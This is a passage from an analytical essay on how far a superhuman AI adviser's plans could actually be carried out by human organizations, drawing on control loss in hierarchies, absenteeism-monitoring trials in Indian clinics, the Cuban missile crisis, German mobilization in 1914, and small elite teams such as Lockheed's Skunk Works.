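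*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett that Williamson drew on. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Reports travelling upwards are also distorted in this way, so a leader may give an oracle an inaccurate account of what is happening.

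Removing layers preserves more of an order's intent only if a, the share that survives each hand-off, stays high enough. If each manager has four subordinates, an order takes six hand-offs to reach 4,096 workers, and 53 percent of the intent survives. With eight subordinates each, it takes four hand-offs, and 66 percent survives if a is unchanged. But managers with twice as many subordinates have less time for each. If a falls below about 85 percent as a result, the flatter organization does worse.

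The model also assumes that nobody lower down corrects a mistake. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this assumption because they find it odd to suppose that an instruction garbled near the top would reach the worker correctly. But a supervisor who receives a strange order can ask what a colleague was told. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* derives Williamson's result from a theory of social influence and shows that ties between people at the same level may limit the loss of control.

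### Refusal, shirking, sabotage and misunderstanding

Suppose a well in the cholera province has no chlorine. The technician may have refused to add any because villagers dislike the taste, or may have stayed at home and reported a visit, which is shirking. A technician whose cousin sells bottled water may have broken the doser, which is sabotage. Or the technician may have thought the order applied only to wells with pumps.

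The minister sees an untreated well in every case, but clearer instructions would help only if staff misunderstood the order. Staff who refuse openly alert the ministry to their objection, while those who shirk or commit sabotage have a reason to hide what they are doing. *Sabotage! Survey Evidence on When it is Acceptable* (Charness and Levine, 2004), which surveyed people about breaking rules at work, found that they considered retaliation more acceptable when it meant failing to do something than actively doing harm. Resentful staff may therefore be more likely to shirk than to commit sabotage.

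Some orders are impossible to carry out in full. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky described teachers, police officers and welfare workers who have more cases than they can handle and must use their own judgement about each. The shortcuts they take become, in effect, the policy the public experiences. Even a loyal technician with eight wells and two broken dosers may have to skip some tests. An oracle could reduce this problem by asking for less, or by stating the goal and leaving the method to the technician, as armies do under mission command.

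Fear of punishment may also matter less than the penalty formula implies. Brehm and Gates, in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, studied American federal, state and local officials using surveys, observation and administrative records. They found that officials' effort depended on the nature of the job, their colleagues and the people they served, and had little to do with supervisors' power to coerce them. If that is generally true, recruitment may matter more than punishment. The evidence is mostly observational, though, and may not apply in countries where, unlike in the United States, officials often fail to turn up for work.

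Even presidents cannot count on their orders being carried out. In *Presidential Power* (1960), Richard Neustadt quoted President Truman's prediction that his successor, General Eisenhower, would give orders as he had in the army and find that nothing happened. Neustadt examined three presidential orders that people did carry out: the dismissal of General MacArthur, the seizure of the steel mills in 1952 and the dispatch of troops to Little Rock in 1957. In each case, people knew the president had given the order himself, its meaning was clear and public, and those who received it had the means to obey and did not doubt his right to give it. Even then, the orders were politically damaging last resorts, and the Supreme Court overturned the steel seizure within two months. Neustadt concluded that a president's power is mainly the power to persuade. A superhuman plan might contain thousands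 of orders, too many for any president to back each one personally.

### Two trials of better monitoring

If subordinates fail to carry out orders mainly because their superiors can't see how much effort they make, better monitoring should help. Researchers tested this in two randomized trials in India, where many government health workers were absent most of the time.

The first took place in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan. In a 2003 survey, the smallest government clinics there were closed 56 percent of the time, usually because the nurse was absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how Seva Mandir, a local nongovernmental organization, gave nurses machines that stamped the date and time. Nurses had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day. The district health administration announced that a nurse who missed more than half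 of those days in a month would lose pay for every absence, and would face suspension after a second such month.

In the main experiment, Seva Mandir monitored 33 randomly chosen single-nurse clinics on Mondays and left 39 similar clinics unmonitored. Field officers making surprise visits from May to October 2006 found nurses present on 59 percent of Mondays in the monitored clinics and 30 percent in the others. From November to the following June, the figure was 43 percent in both groups. In a smaller experiment with additional nurses at larger clinics, the benefit lasted longer but had also disappeared by the end.

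Absences did not increase in the official records, because more of the missed days were counted as "exempt", meaning that the nurse had supposedly been doing other official work. Only the nurses' supervisors could check these claims. Official meetings had not become more frequent, but nurses were reporting more field work, which was almost impossible to verify. Some of the stamping machines also looked as if someone had thrown them against a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp, and could avoid getting a new one by staying away from the clinic.

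Banerjee and colleagues suggest that local health officials had a reason to accept the nurses' excuses. The head of the district had proposed the incentives, so the officials probably could not refuse openly, but they were the ones who heard the nurses' complaints. By accepting excuses, they followed the rules on paper and gave the district head no grounds for disciplining anyone. In *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, J-PAL blames supervisors' discretion over the incentives. But a scheme without discretion would have punished nurses who really were out vaccinating children.

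The second trial, in Karnataka, tested a programme that the state government had designed. Dhaliwal and Hanna randomly assigned 140 of 322 health centres to receive fingerprint readers, which staff had to use when they arrived and left. A mobile phone sent the data to the state capital, where officials were supposed to deduct unauthorized absences from each person's leave.

During surprise visits, medical staff were present 37 percent of the time at the comparison centres and 5.5 percentage points more often at the centres with readers, an increase of about 15 percent. The improvement came from nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists, whose attendance was 18 percent higher. The readers had no detectable effect on doctors, who were present only 31 percent of the time at the comparison centres.

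Officials never made the deductions. To take a day from someone's accumulated leave, they had to send two successive notices and consider the reply to each. A director in the state capital then had to approve the deduction, and a separate department had to record it. Sub-district officers, who had to start the process, expected doctors to come in only about 16 days a month and approved nearly all their requests for exemptions. When the head of the programme rebuked these officers in three video conferences, they apologized and promised to do better, but attendance did not increase.

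The state government was divided about enforcement. A fifth of the health centres had a vacant doctor's post, and officials feared that strict rules would drive more doctors into private practice. This fear was reasonable, since even without penalties, doctors and nurses at the monitored centres were less satisfied with their jobs, and new nurses, technicians and pharmacists were less likely to join those centres. Senior officials eventually ended the programme because they were unable or unwilling to enforce the penalties.

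Higher attendance did not always improve care. In Udaipur, the number of patients did not rise even when more nurses came to work. In Karnataka, the share of babies with low birth weight fell by 4.6 percentage points from about 18 percent, although this estimate is imprecise and uses weights that mothers reported. Women near the monitored centres also paid more for deliveries and knew less about the state benefits they could claim. Dhaliwal and Hanna think staff may have taken more from patients to make up for the burden of monitoring, which would be an example of effort shifting to unmeasured activities.

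Monitoring can work much better when the organization that wants the work also controls the pay. Seva Mandir had already tried a similar scheme in its own schools, where it used cameras to track teachers' attendance and tied their salaries to it. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) found that the scheme cut teacher absence by 21 percentage points and raised test scores. The comparison is imperfect because teachers and nurses do different jobs under different contracts. But in both government trials, officials had good information about absences and did very little with it.

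### When people doubt the plan

Subordinates may also depart from a plan because they believe it is wrong. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, models this using Eric Van den Steen's theory of strategy, which defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices that can guide all the others. Different managers are responsible for different decisions in the same project. A decision earns money if it suits the outside world, and also if it fits the other decisions, as small-batch production fits a luxury brand. Managers with identical information can still disagree about which choice is best.

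A strategist with control over a decision simply makes it. One without control can only recommend a choice, which the manager follows with probability ρ. The probability that the manager makes the right decision is then

ρνₛ + (1 − ρ)νₘ

where νₛ and νₘ are the strategist's and the manager's own chances of being right. In one of Gans's examples, an AI strategist is 90 percent confident, a development team is 60 percent confident, and ρ is 0.8. Gans calculates that the AI's recommendation is worth 0.8 × 0.6/0.9, or 53 percent of what control over the decision would be worth.

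The factor 0.6/0.9 appears because Gans values a recommendation that the team follows at the team's confidence instead of the AI's. If the AI really is right 90 percent of the time, then by the formula above its recommendation raises the chance of a right decision from 60 to 84 percent. Giving the AI control would raise it to 90 percent, so the recommendation achieves 80 percent of the possible gain. The lower figure, based on the team's confidence, may be more realistic if people put less effort into a plan they doubt.

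Gans presents the paper as a thought experiment, and it has no data on how often managers would follow an AI. It also assumes that AI does best where data is plentiful and that people keep an advantage where intuition matters. An oracle better than every human expert would have the advantage in both. But people may be least willing to follow surprising advice whose reasoning they cannot check, which could include some of the oracle's most valuable advice.

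An AI could explain its plan to every manager at once, as Gans points out, whereas a chief executive's explanation has to pass through the hierarchy. In Williamson's model, this would replace six hand-offs with one, so 90 percent of the intent would get through instead of 53 percent. Explaining the plan directly might also settle some honest disagreements. But explanation would not have done much to reduce absence at the clinics in Udaipur, where the nurses already knew they were supposed to come to work.

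### Who would enforce better incentives

A superhuman adviser could surely design better incentives than those in the two trials. It might have foreseen that nurses would break the machines. Seva Mandir changed the rules only in September 2007, when it began requiring nurses to hand in a broken machine and collect it within three days. The adviser might also have proposed a bargain for Karnataka's doctors, such as a shorter working week in return for reliable attendance, which Dhaliwal and Hanna raise as a possibility. This could make enforcement easier, because officials would be less afraid of losing doctors.

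But someone still has to impose the penalties. Suppose three officials must act before anyone loses pay, and each does so half the time. Then only one detected absence in eight leads to a penalty. An adviser could recommend a penalty eight times as large, but officials who hesitate to deduct one day's pay will probably hesitate even more to deduct eight. The adviser could also recommend rewarding officials who enforce the rules, but then someone above them has to check that they do, and that person may also prefer to avoid complaints.

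Automatic deductions would bypass some of these people, but in Karnataka the rules on leave applied to every civil servant in the state, and Dhaliwal and Hanna judged them nearly impossible to change without enormous political and bureaucratic will. A private firm's owner who already controls pay could adopt an oracle's scheme much faster. A minister without that control might do better with a plan that relies on people who already want to do the work, if there are enough of them.

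## Case studies of organizational routines in crises

Even people eager to obey an order may not know how to carry it out together. A fire crew knows how to work together because its members have done the same job many times. Organization theorists call such repeated patterns of joint work "routines". A standard operating procedure is a written routine.

### How routines store what an organization can do

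In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the example of a fire station, where one alarm sets off a long series of actions that everyone has already learned. Nobody has to decide things like who will drive, so the crew is free to think about whatever is new, such as the layout of the burning building.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a firm stores most of its practical knowledge in its routines. Each person knows one part of the work and recognizes the signals to perform it, and no manual describes the whole routine. People retain this knowledge by using it, so an organization may lose a routine that nobody has performed for years, even if it still has the manual.

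The political scientist Graham Allison applied this idea to governments in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) and expanded the argument in *Essence of Decision* (1971). In his organizational model, leaders can choose only among the routines their organizations already have. He compares them to a quarterback in American football, who cannot direct ten other players once the ball is moving and therefore calls a play the team has practised. New routines are usually small changes to old ones, and large changes tend to come only after a disaster. Allison concluded that an organization's current behaviour is the best predictor of what it will do next.

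One of his examples is Tsar Nicholas II, who he says had only two options in 1914, full mobilization or none. This slightly oversimplifies what happened. Nicholas ordered a partial mobilization on 29 July, but his generals had no workable plan for one and persuaded him to order a full mobilization the next day. Leaders can order something their organizations have not planned for, but they may not get it.

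### The Soviet missile sites in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, planned to announce them in November, when it would be too late for the United States to stop him. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October.

Soviet troops had hidden the missiles very well on the way there. *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (Statsenko, 1962), written that December, describes their methods. Convoys carried missiles only between midnight and five in the morning. The men wore Cuban uniforms and used memorized Spanish phrases. Other trucks drove decoy routes, and Cuban units staged road accidents.

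At the launch sites, however, the crews set up their equipment much as they did at home. The Office of the Historian's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, an American intelligence assessment from that October, lists two sites near San Cristóbal with eight missiles and four launchers each. Analysts recognized the layout from U-2 photographs of missile units in the Soviet Union. Allison's model suggests that the builders were simply following their routine. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) points out that they may also have had sound engineering reasons.

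Soviet participants have since confirmed that they did. Yesin (2013), who served in Cuba as a young lieutenant, explains in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that the equipment had to stand in a straight line so that crews could raise the missiles upright. The layout was therefore a technical necessity, but habit better explains the camouflage. The troops brought nets that matched the conifer forests of Russia and stood out among palm trees 10 to 20 metres apart. They were also used to living in dug shelters, but heavy rain and humidity ruled these out. According to Statsenko, the tents they put up instead were one of the main signs that gave them away.

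Yesin blames the poor camouflage partly on secrecy. Only a few General Staff officers planned the operation, and none of them was a missile specialist. But a CIA history of the deception mentions missile construction specialists in the first delegation to Havana, so some expertise was available. Yesin also blames an unrealistic deadline. Crews worked 16 to 18 hours a day in the rain to meet it.

In July, Statsenko saw from the air that the palms covered only a sixteenth of the ground. He and his colleagues warned their superiors, according to an article by the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, which Vandenbroeck reposted. The warning never reached Khrushchev. An oracle would probably not have needed it, because information about Cuban vegetation was easy to find. The oracle could also have told the planners that Cuban power stations ran at 60 hertz, which made their electricity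 useless for the Soviet equipment. Statsenko complained that somebody should have known this before the survey began. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, which introduces Soviet documents declassified in 2022, adds that troops reported corrosion and blown fuses in the tropical climate for months before Moscow acted.

Better advice would have helped less with another of Statsenko's complaints. Before the division left, the army replaced about 500 of its officers and up to 1,000 other soldiers, which he thought had badly damaged the crews' teamwork. He knew the professional ability of only one of his five regimental commanders. Even so, the first regiment was ready for combat on 20 October, about six weeks after its first ship docked. Its men had trained to launch missiles, though they had not expected to do it in Cuba.

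### The air strike and the blockade

President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred an air strike that would destroy the missiles in Cuba and little else. According to Allison, the Air Force already had contingency plans for action there, and it proposed a much larger attack, with as many as 500 sorties against missile sites, depots, airports and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney told Kennedy that he could guarantee no more than 90 percent effectiveness for a limited strike.

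Air Force planners had never studied the limited strike in detail. They ruled it out because they had classified the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to require bombing a wide area. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days. This made the limited strike a serious option, but by then Kennedy had already chosen a blockade.

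The Navy had a detailed plan for the blockade too, but Kennedy wanted to give Khrushchev more time to think. The British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba, and according to published accounts, Kennedy had the line moved despite the Navy's protests. Allison doubted that the Navy had obeyed. A destroyer boarded the freighter Marcula 180 miles north-east of Nassau on Friday morning, after following it since about 10.30 the night before. Allison calculated from this that the destroyer must have been on the original line, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba.

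This is weak evidence. A freighter travelling at 10 to 20 knots would cover roughly 90 to 190 nautical miles in that time, so the place of boarding doesn't reliably show where the chase began. The destroyer could also have left a closer line to meet the ship. If the line did move, Kennedy changed a military plan within days and with little difficulty, which is the opposite of what Allison concluded.

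In Allison's account, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara went to the Navy's command centre and asked what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Admiral George Anderson waved a manual of Navy regulations at him and shouted that it was all in there. Anderson then suggested that McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

The exact position of the blockade line probably mattered less than either man thought. Allison believed that the Soviet ships heading for it had stopped on Wednesday 24 October. Michael Dobbs, who reconstructed their positions for *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), found that the ships carrying missiles had turned back the day before, while still hundreds of miles away. Statsenko wrote that the build-up of his division practically ended when Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October.

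### The Kaiser's change of mind in August 1914

On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German forces to prepare for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans", as German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)* records. The plans sent most of the army west to attack France and only a small part east against Russia. Soon after the order, a telegram from the German ambassador in London seemed to promise that Britain would keep France out of the war. Delighted, the Kaiser called back Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, and told him to march the whole army east.

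Moltke replied that it could not be done. According to HistoryNet, he said the arrangements had taken a year of intricate work and that without them the army would be a disorganized mob with no supplies. The plan used 11,000 trains running at ten-minute intervals, according to a passage quoted by Chicago Boyz (2018). The Kaiser answered bitterly that Moltke's uncle, who had led Prussia's armies to victory over France in 1870, would have given a different answer. Historydraft's *Wrong Information* describes how the Kaiser held back the march into Luxembourg until a telegram from King George V cleared up the misunderstanding. The Kaiser then told Moltke to do as he liked.

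The head of the army's railway division, Hermann von Staabs, heard about this exchange only after the war and disagreed with Moltke. According to Fandom, he wrote a book about a contingency plan the army had for such a situation. Barbara Tuchman, in *The Guns of August* (1962), reports his claim that he could have sent four of the seven armies east by 15 August. Nobody tested this, and Staabs had his division's reputation to defend. Four armies are fewer than the Kaiser asked for, but sending them east would have made it a very different war.

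Moltke had few options, partly because in April 1913 his own General Staff had scrapped its separate plan for a deployment in the east. His second objection was that the French could attack the Germans from behind while they were fighting Russia, which would have been a problem however well the trains ran. The Kaiser needed to hear the two objections separately, and to ask Staabs about the first.

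### Objections to Allison's reasoning

Allison inferred that organizations behave simply and predictably because they follow simple rules. Bendor and Hammond show that this does not follow. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, but more possible games than anyone could ever explore. Even one rule can produce erratic behaviour. In one of their examples, each decision x depends only on the one before:

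xₜ₊₁ = 3.7 × xₜ × (1 − xₜ)

Starting from 0.4, the next values are about 0.89, 0.37, 0.86, 0.44, 0.91 and 0.29. With the rule and the starting point, anyone can calculate the whole series, but a forecaster who expects each value to be close to the last will be badly wrong at every step.

Combining routines also greatly increases the number of possible plans. An organization with 20 routines could choose and order five different ones in about 1.9 million ways. Most would be pointless, but an oracle could search them all and might find a good plan that no officer had thought of. The comparison with chess is too optimistic, though, because military units, unlike chess pieces, need to practise together, and the risks at each handover multiply, as they did with the clearances in Oakland.

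Bendor and Hammond also think that Allison judged routines by the wrong standard. He compared organizations with a perfectly rational individual, which makes their procedures look clumsy. A fairer comparison is with ordinary people who must invent every procedure on the spot. Without routines, the United States could hardly have photographed the missile sites or run a blockade.

Other researchers doubt that routines are as fixed as Allison thought. *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (Feldman and Pentland) distinguishes the general idea of a routine from what particular people do on a particular day. People adjust what they do to the circumstances, and some of these adjustments become part of the routine. An earlier paper, *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman 2000), describes this happening in a university housing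 department, where staff kept revising procedures such as the one for moving students into their residence halls.

The Soviet convoys in Cuba show that soldiers can adapt too. But people improve a routine mostly by repeating it. A housing department can do that every year, whereas Germany had not mobilized its whole army since 1870. Its officers could refine the plan on paper and in exercises, but they had almost no experience of carrying it out.

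Historians study October 1962 because it nearly led to nuclear war, and August 1914 because it led to a world war. Two cases chosen this way cannot show how often leaders fail because an organization lacks a routine, or how long a new routine usually takes to build. The details of both cases also remain in dispute. Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book failed to explain the missile crisis. Allison described his own general propositions as no more than tendencies.

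### What an adviser could do with the menu

Kennedy and the Kaiser made decisions without knowing exactly what their forces could do. An oracle with access to every unit's plans, equipment lists and training records could have told them within minutes. Officers might slant their reports, like the crews competing for a truck, but the oracle could guard against this by asking for facts instead of conclusions. For example, it is harder to give a misleading answer to "How long does it take to move one of these missiles?" than to "Can we destroy them all?"

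When an organization has not already prepared a plan, the delay in carrying it out depends on what is missing. Moltke's plan took a year to prepare, and much of that time must have gone into calculating timetables, which an oracle could do very quickly. Stationmasters, train crews and supply officers would still have had to receive the new timetables and learn their parts. Even two months would have been too long for this, because the Kaiser wanted to send the army east at once.

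Small changes to an existing routine should need less rehearsal. This may be one reason American cities have adopted proven improvements more readily when they changed a letter the city already sent than when they required a new one. But even a change that looks minor can take time. In October 1962 the Air Force won a dispute with the CIA over who should fly the U-2 across western Cuba, and its pilots then had to train on the CIA's modified aircraft. The flight that found the missiles took place ten days after officials had decided on it, partly because of the dispute and the training.

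An oracle could probably have helped the Kaiser more in 1913 than in August 1914. It could have advised the General Staff to keep its eastern plan up to date and to practise switching between that plan and the western one. No army has time to rehearse for every possible war, so the oracle would also have had to predict which few plans the army was most likely to need.

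## Case studies of small elite teams

A leader who cannot wait for a large organization to learn a new routine can pick a few very good people and let them work by their own rules. The best-known such group is the Skunk Works, which Clarence "Kelly" Johnson set up in 1943 inside the aircraft maker Lockheed. It built America's first operational jet fighter, the P-80, and the U-2 spy plane that photographed the missile sites in Cuba. If a team like Johnson's could carry out most of an oracle's plans, the slowness of ministries and armies would matter much less.

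### The P-80 and the U-2

In May 1943 the Army Air Forces invited Lockheed to design a fighter around a British jet engine. A month later Lockheed offered to build one in about 180 days, and it received a letter contract within a week, according to Ortensie's *75th Anniversary of the P-80*. Kelly Johnson's team finished in 143 days, according to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy*.

The P-80 then could not fly because it had no working engine. The first engine arrived from England on 2 November, but an engine accident on 17 November prevented the planned flight, and a replacement took until 29 December. The aircraft first flew on 8 January 1944.

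Producing the P-80 in quantity took much longer. Lockheed delivered 13 test aircraft by December 1944, three months early, but only two contributed to the war, flying reconnaissance missions in Italy. Weapons and Warfare reports that the army ordered 5,000 P-80s and had received 45 of the production version when the war ended. That was less than one percent of the order, 20 months after the first flight.

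Getting permission for the U-2 took almost as long as building it. Lockheed offered the Air Force a design in May 1954, and the Air Force turned it down. A panel of scientists led by Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, took up the idea, but CIA director Allen Dulles was reluctant and some Air Force officials preferred a rival aircraft. In early November, Land and his colleague James Killian went directly to President Eisenhower. According to the CIA (1992) history of the programme, Eisenhower agreed on condition that the project stay out of the Defense Department's bureaucracy. He gave the formal go-ahead on 24 November.

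Johnson had gathered a team of engineers by 3 December, and they had frozen the basic design by 10 December, according to Core Memory's *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works*. The CIA signed a letter contract on 22 December and a formal one on 2 March 1955. Between the two contracts, Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the CIA, mailed a cheque for $1.25 million to Johnson's home, according to the National Security Archive (2013). The U-2 made its first planned flight on 4 August, two days after the date Johnson had promised. It first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956.

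Johnson started with about two dozen engineers. The team grew to just over 80 people, who worked 65 hours a week. Even at peak production of the first 50 aircraft, only about 600 people worked on them at two plants.

### Johnson's 14 rules

Johnson eventually wrote down how he thought such projects should work. Most of his rules cut a particular cost of large organizations.

| Rule | Cost it reduced |
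|---|---|
| 1. The manager controls the whole programme and reports to a division president or higher | Waiting for approval from several layers of managers |
| 2. Customer and contractor both keep small, strong project offices | Negotiation between large staffs |
| 3. The project uses 10 to 25 percent of the usual number of people | Coordination overhead |
| 4. Engineers can change drawings easily | Formal reviews of each change |
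| 5. Staff write few reports but record important work thoroughly | Paperwork |
| 6. Managers review past and projected costs every month | Overruns discovered too late |
| 7. The contractor chooses subcontractors | Slow government bidding procedures |
| 8. Suppliers do more of the basic inspection | Repeated checks of the same part |
| 9. The contractor flies the first tests | Handing the aircraft to a separate test organization |
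| 10. Both sides agree in advance which military specifications to ignore | Later disputes and unnecessary requirements |
| 11. The customer pays on time | Stoppages for lack of money |
| 12. Customer and contractor trust each other and talk daily | Letters and misunderstandings |
| 13. Outsiders have very little access | Interference and interruptions |
| 14. Pay does not depend on how many people someone supervises | Managers' incentive to build large departments |

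Besides saving wages, Rule 3 reduces the number of possible links between team members. A team of 25 has only about a sixteenth as many as a team of 100. Johnson also kept his engineers within 50 feet of the assembly line. When mechanics ran into a problem, they gathered around the drawing table and the engineers pencilled in a change, so design fixes usually took hours instead of days or weeks.

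Bissell made similar arrangements on the customer's side. His office had its own staff for contracts, money, security and supplies, so it did not have to ask other parts of the CIA for help. It also gave Lockheed performance targets instead of the Air Force's more rigid technical specifications.

Alan Brown, chief engineer of the F-117 stealth aircraft, later compared the Air Force teams that oversaw the F-117 and the F-22 fighter, which had seven and 130 people. The F-117 took about five years from the start of full development to entering service, and the F-22 took about 14. That is nearly a threefold increase, much less than the nearly nineteenfold increase in team size, although Brown suggested that the time from starting the airframes to entering service had grown in about the same proportion as the teams. The F-22 was also a more complicated aircraft, so oversight can explain only part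 of the gap.

An oracle could write rules like these in seconds, but Johnson had already published his, and *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* quotes his complaint that "very seldom has the formula been followed." One reason is that a firm cannot adopt the whole list alone, because the customer has to keep its own office small, pay promptly, accept fewer reports and let the contractor test the product. Johnson's successor, Ben Rich, told an audience at the Air Force Academy in 1990 that the approach was no cure-all and needed everyone involved to agree to it.

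### What the small team borrowed

The U-2 team could stay small partly because other organizations did much of the work. The Air Force handed over engines that Pratt & Whitney was already building for bombers and fighters. The first cameras were modified Air Force models, because a new design would have taken almost a year. The Air Force also committed more people to the project than the CIA did.

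A later U-2 camera shows how a huge gain in thinking speed can fail to produce a useful result. James Baker, a Harvard lens designer, used an early computer to calculate how light would pass through a very long lens, finishing in 16 days what would once have taken years. But when engineers tested the camera in flight in January 1957, they found it too sensitive to the aircraft's vibration and very hard to aim, so they shelved it. An oracle might well have predicted the vibration, but only if someone had supplied good measurements of how the aircraft shook.

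### Two projects that needed mass execution

The Manhattan Project also had a small scientific core. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to put the whole project's peak at 125,310 employees. The big sites were Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium.

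Even that figure understates the effort, because workers kept leaving. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20 percent a month, so keeping 10,000 builders on site would mean hiring 2,000 new ones every month. Wellerstein estimates that making the bombs took about half a million people.

At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one who was fired. About a fifth of those who resigned blamed poor working or living conditions, which better planning could have improved. A larger share left because they were ill. An oracle might also have reduced construction. The Manhattan Project built plants for three methods of enriching uranium because nobody was sure which would work well enough. Good advice could perhaps have made one or two of them unnecessary, but workers would still have had to build the rest.

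The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* points out that the vast majority of Manhattan Project workers did not know what the project was for. This is encouraging for an oracle's owner, because a few people who understand a plan can direct hundreds of thousands who don't, although they still have to recruit, house and pay those workers.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme announced in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, had a much smaller staff because it relied on existing firms. In *COVID-19* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted 76 Defense Department officials assigned to the operation. Hundreds of health officials also worked on related tasks. Hall and Packard (2022), in *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group*, describe an office where people made decisions on the spot and met every morning to share information. Both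 took part in the operation, so they may be inclined to praise it.

Drug companies made the vaccines, and firms such as McKesson, FedEx and UPS delivered them to more than 91,000 sites. The office mainly helped by removing delays between steps. For example, the government took on the financial risk of manufacturing vaccines before trials had finished, so companies didn't have to wait for the results. Regulators authorized the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, less than seven months after the programme began.

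Scientists at Moderna and in government had settled the genetic sequence for Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine by 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese researchers published the genome of the virus. Testing the vaccine and preparing to manufacture it took another eleven months, and faster thinking could have saved very little of that time.

Production then fell behind the original goals. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, about a third of what they had agreed to provide by the end of March. There were too few suitable factories. One plant waited four to twelve weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. Officials asked for 16 military staff to work in quality control at two other plants until the plants could hire their own. The government helped by putting vaccine makers' orders ahead of others, a power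 a private team would not have.

Hall and Packard acknowledge that the operation had all the resources it needed, and that some of its methods may not be feasible outside an emergency. Some of its skills left with the military staff. When the operation closed at the end of 2021, the health department had no documented strategy for filling staff gaps in four of the seven areas it had assessed, according to GAO.

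### Startups built around AI

AI may now let small teams do work that used to require whole departments. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared American startups built around AI with others in the same industry and funding cohort. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the sample consisted of nearly 2,900 firms from the startup programme Y Combinator and tens of thousands of other venture-backed companies.

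The AI-native firms had 25 percent fewer employees, so a typical one might have 15 people instead of 20. Their share of engineers was 13 percent higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level staff were each about 15 percent lower. Because the firms were also smaller, they would have about 36 percent fewer entry-level workers. Fortune (2026) reported 15 percent fewer, which is the difference in share.

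Investors valued the two groups of firms about equally, so the AI-native ones were worth a third more per employee. Kim and Koning attribute this partly to AI changing how staff work, but more to firms building AI into what they sell. *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped* gives the example of FazeShift, whose AI agents resolve exceptions that would otherwise need a department.

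The comparison shows that AI-native startups are smaller, but it doesn't show that AI is the reason. Their founders may have wanted small firms anyway. The startups also hire different people, who tend to be senior, from elite universities and based in Silicon Valley, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*. Valuations are a poor measure of output, because investors were paying for expected growth during an AI boom.

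The startups may also be smaller partly because other companies' staff do some of their work. A startup that rents a model from a large AI company depends on that company's engineers and data centres, much as Johnson depended on Pratt & Whitney. The firms in the study got their first funding by 2024, so later ones with better AI agents may be smaller still. But a study of venture-backed startups cannot show whether a ministry could deliver the same services with a quarter fewer people.

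Small size also doesn't guarantee good results. Kim and Kang analysed more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users rank new products, in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*. Launches by solo founders rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, but teams still dominated the top ranks. This fits the Procter & Gamble trial, where pairs with AI produced more of the best proposals.

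### How far to trust the success stories

People remember the Skunk Works because it succeeded. Suppose companies set up 100 special teams and 20 of them succeed. If historians write about half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures, readers will find ten successes and four failures, and the success rate will appear to be 71 percent instead of 20 percent.

One useful comparison for the U-2 is Bell's X-16, a rival aircraft for the same kind of mission, which was due to be ready in spring 1956 at the earliest, at least seven months after the U-2 flew. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the X-16's schedule was never tested and the aircraft was a heavier, twin-engine design. Johnson saved weight by making the U-2 very fragile. Its early engines often cut out at high altitude, and four of the first 20 aircraft crashed in 1956.

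The effect of Johnson's rules is also hard to separate from the effect of the people he chose. He took engineers from other Lockheed projects without being able to tell their supervisors why. One team can gain a lot this way, but a company can't staff every project with its best people. An oracle could reduce this problem by giving an average engineer the knowledge of an excellent one. The team would still need skilled mechanics, whose tacit knowledge is harder to supply, and a customer willing to leave it alone. Johnson had earned the customer's trust with earlier aircraft, but a new team with an oracle would not have his record.

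### When a small team could bypass a bureaucracy

A small team with a superhuman adviser would be most likely to succeed if it had to produce a design, a computer program or a few machines. Someone with authority over everyone who could block the project would have to exempt it from the usual approvals and keep protecting it. Eisenhower could do this for the U-2, but the owner of a private firm could not exempt a team from aviation law. The team would also need money in advance and suppliers who already made most of the parts. Under those conditions, the adviser could plausibly help a few dozen people do what now takes thousands, especially if most of the usual work is analysis and paperwork.

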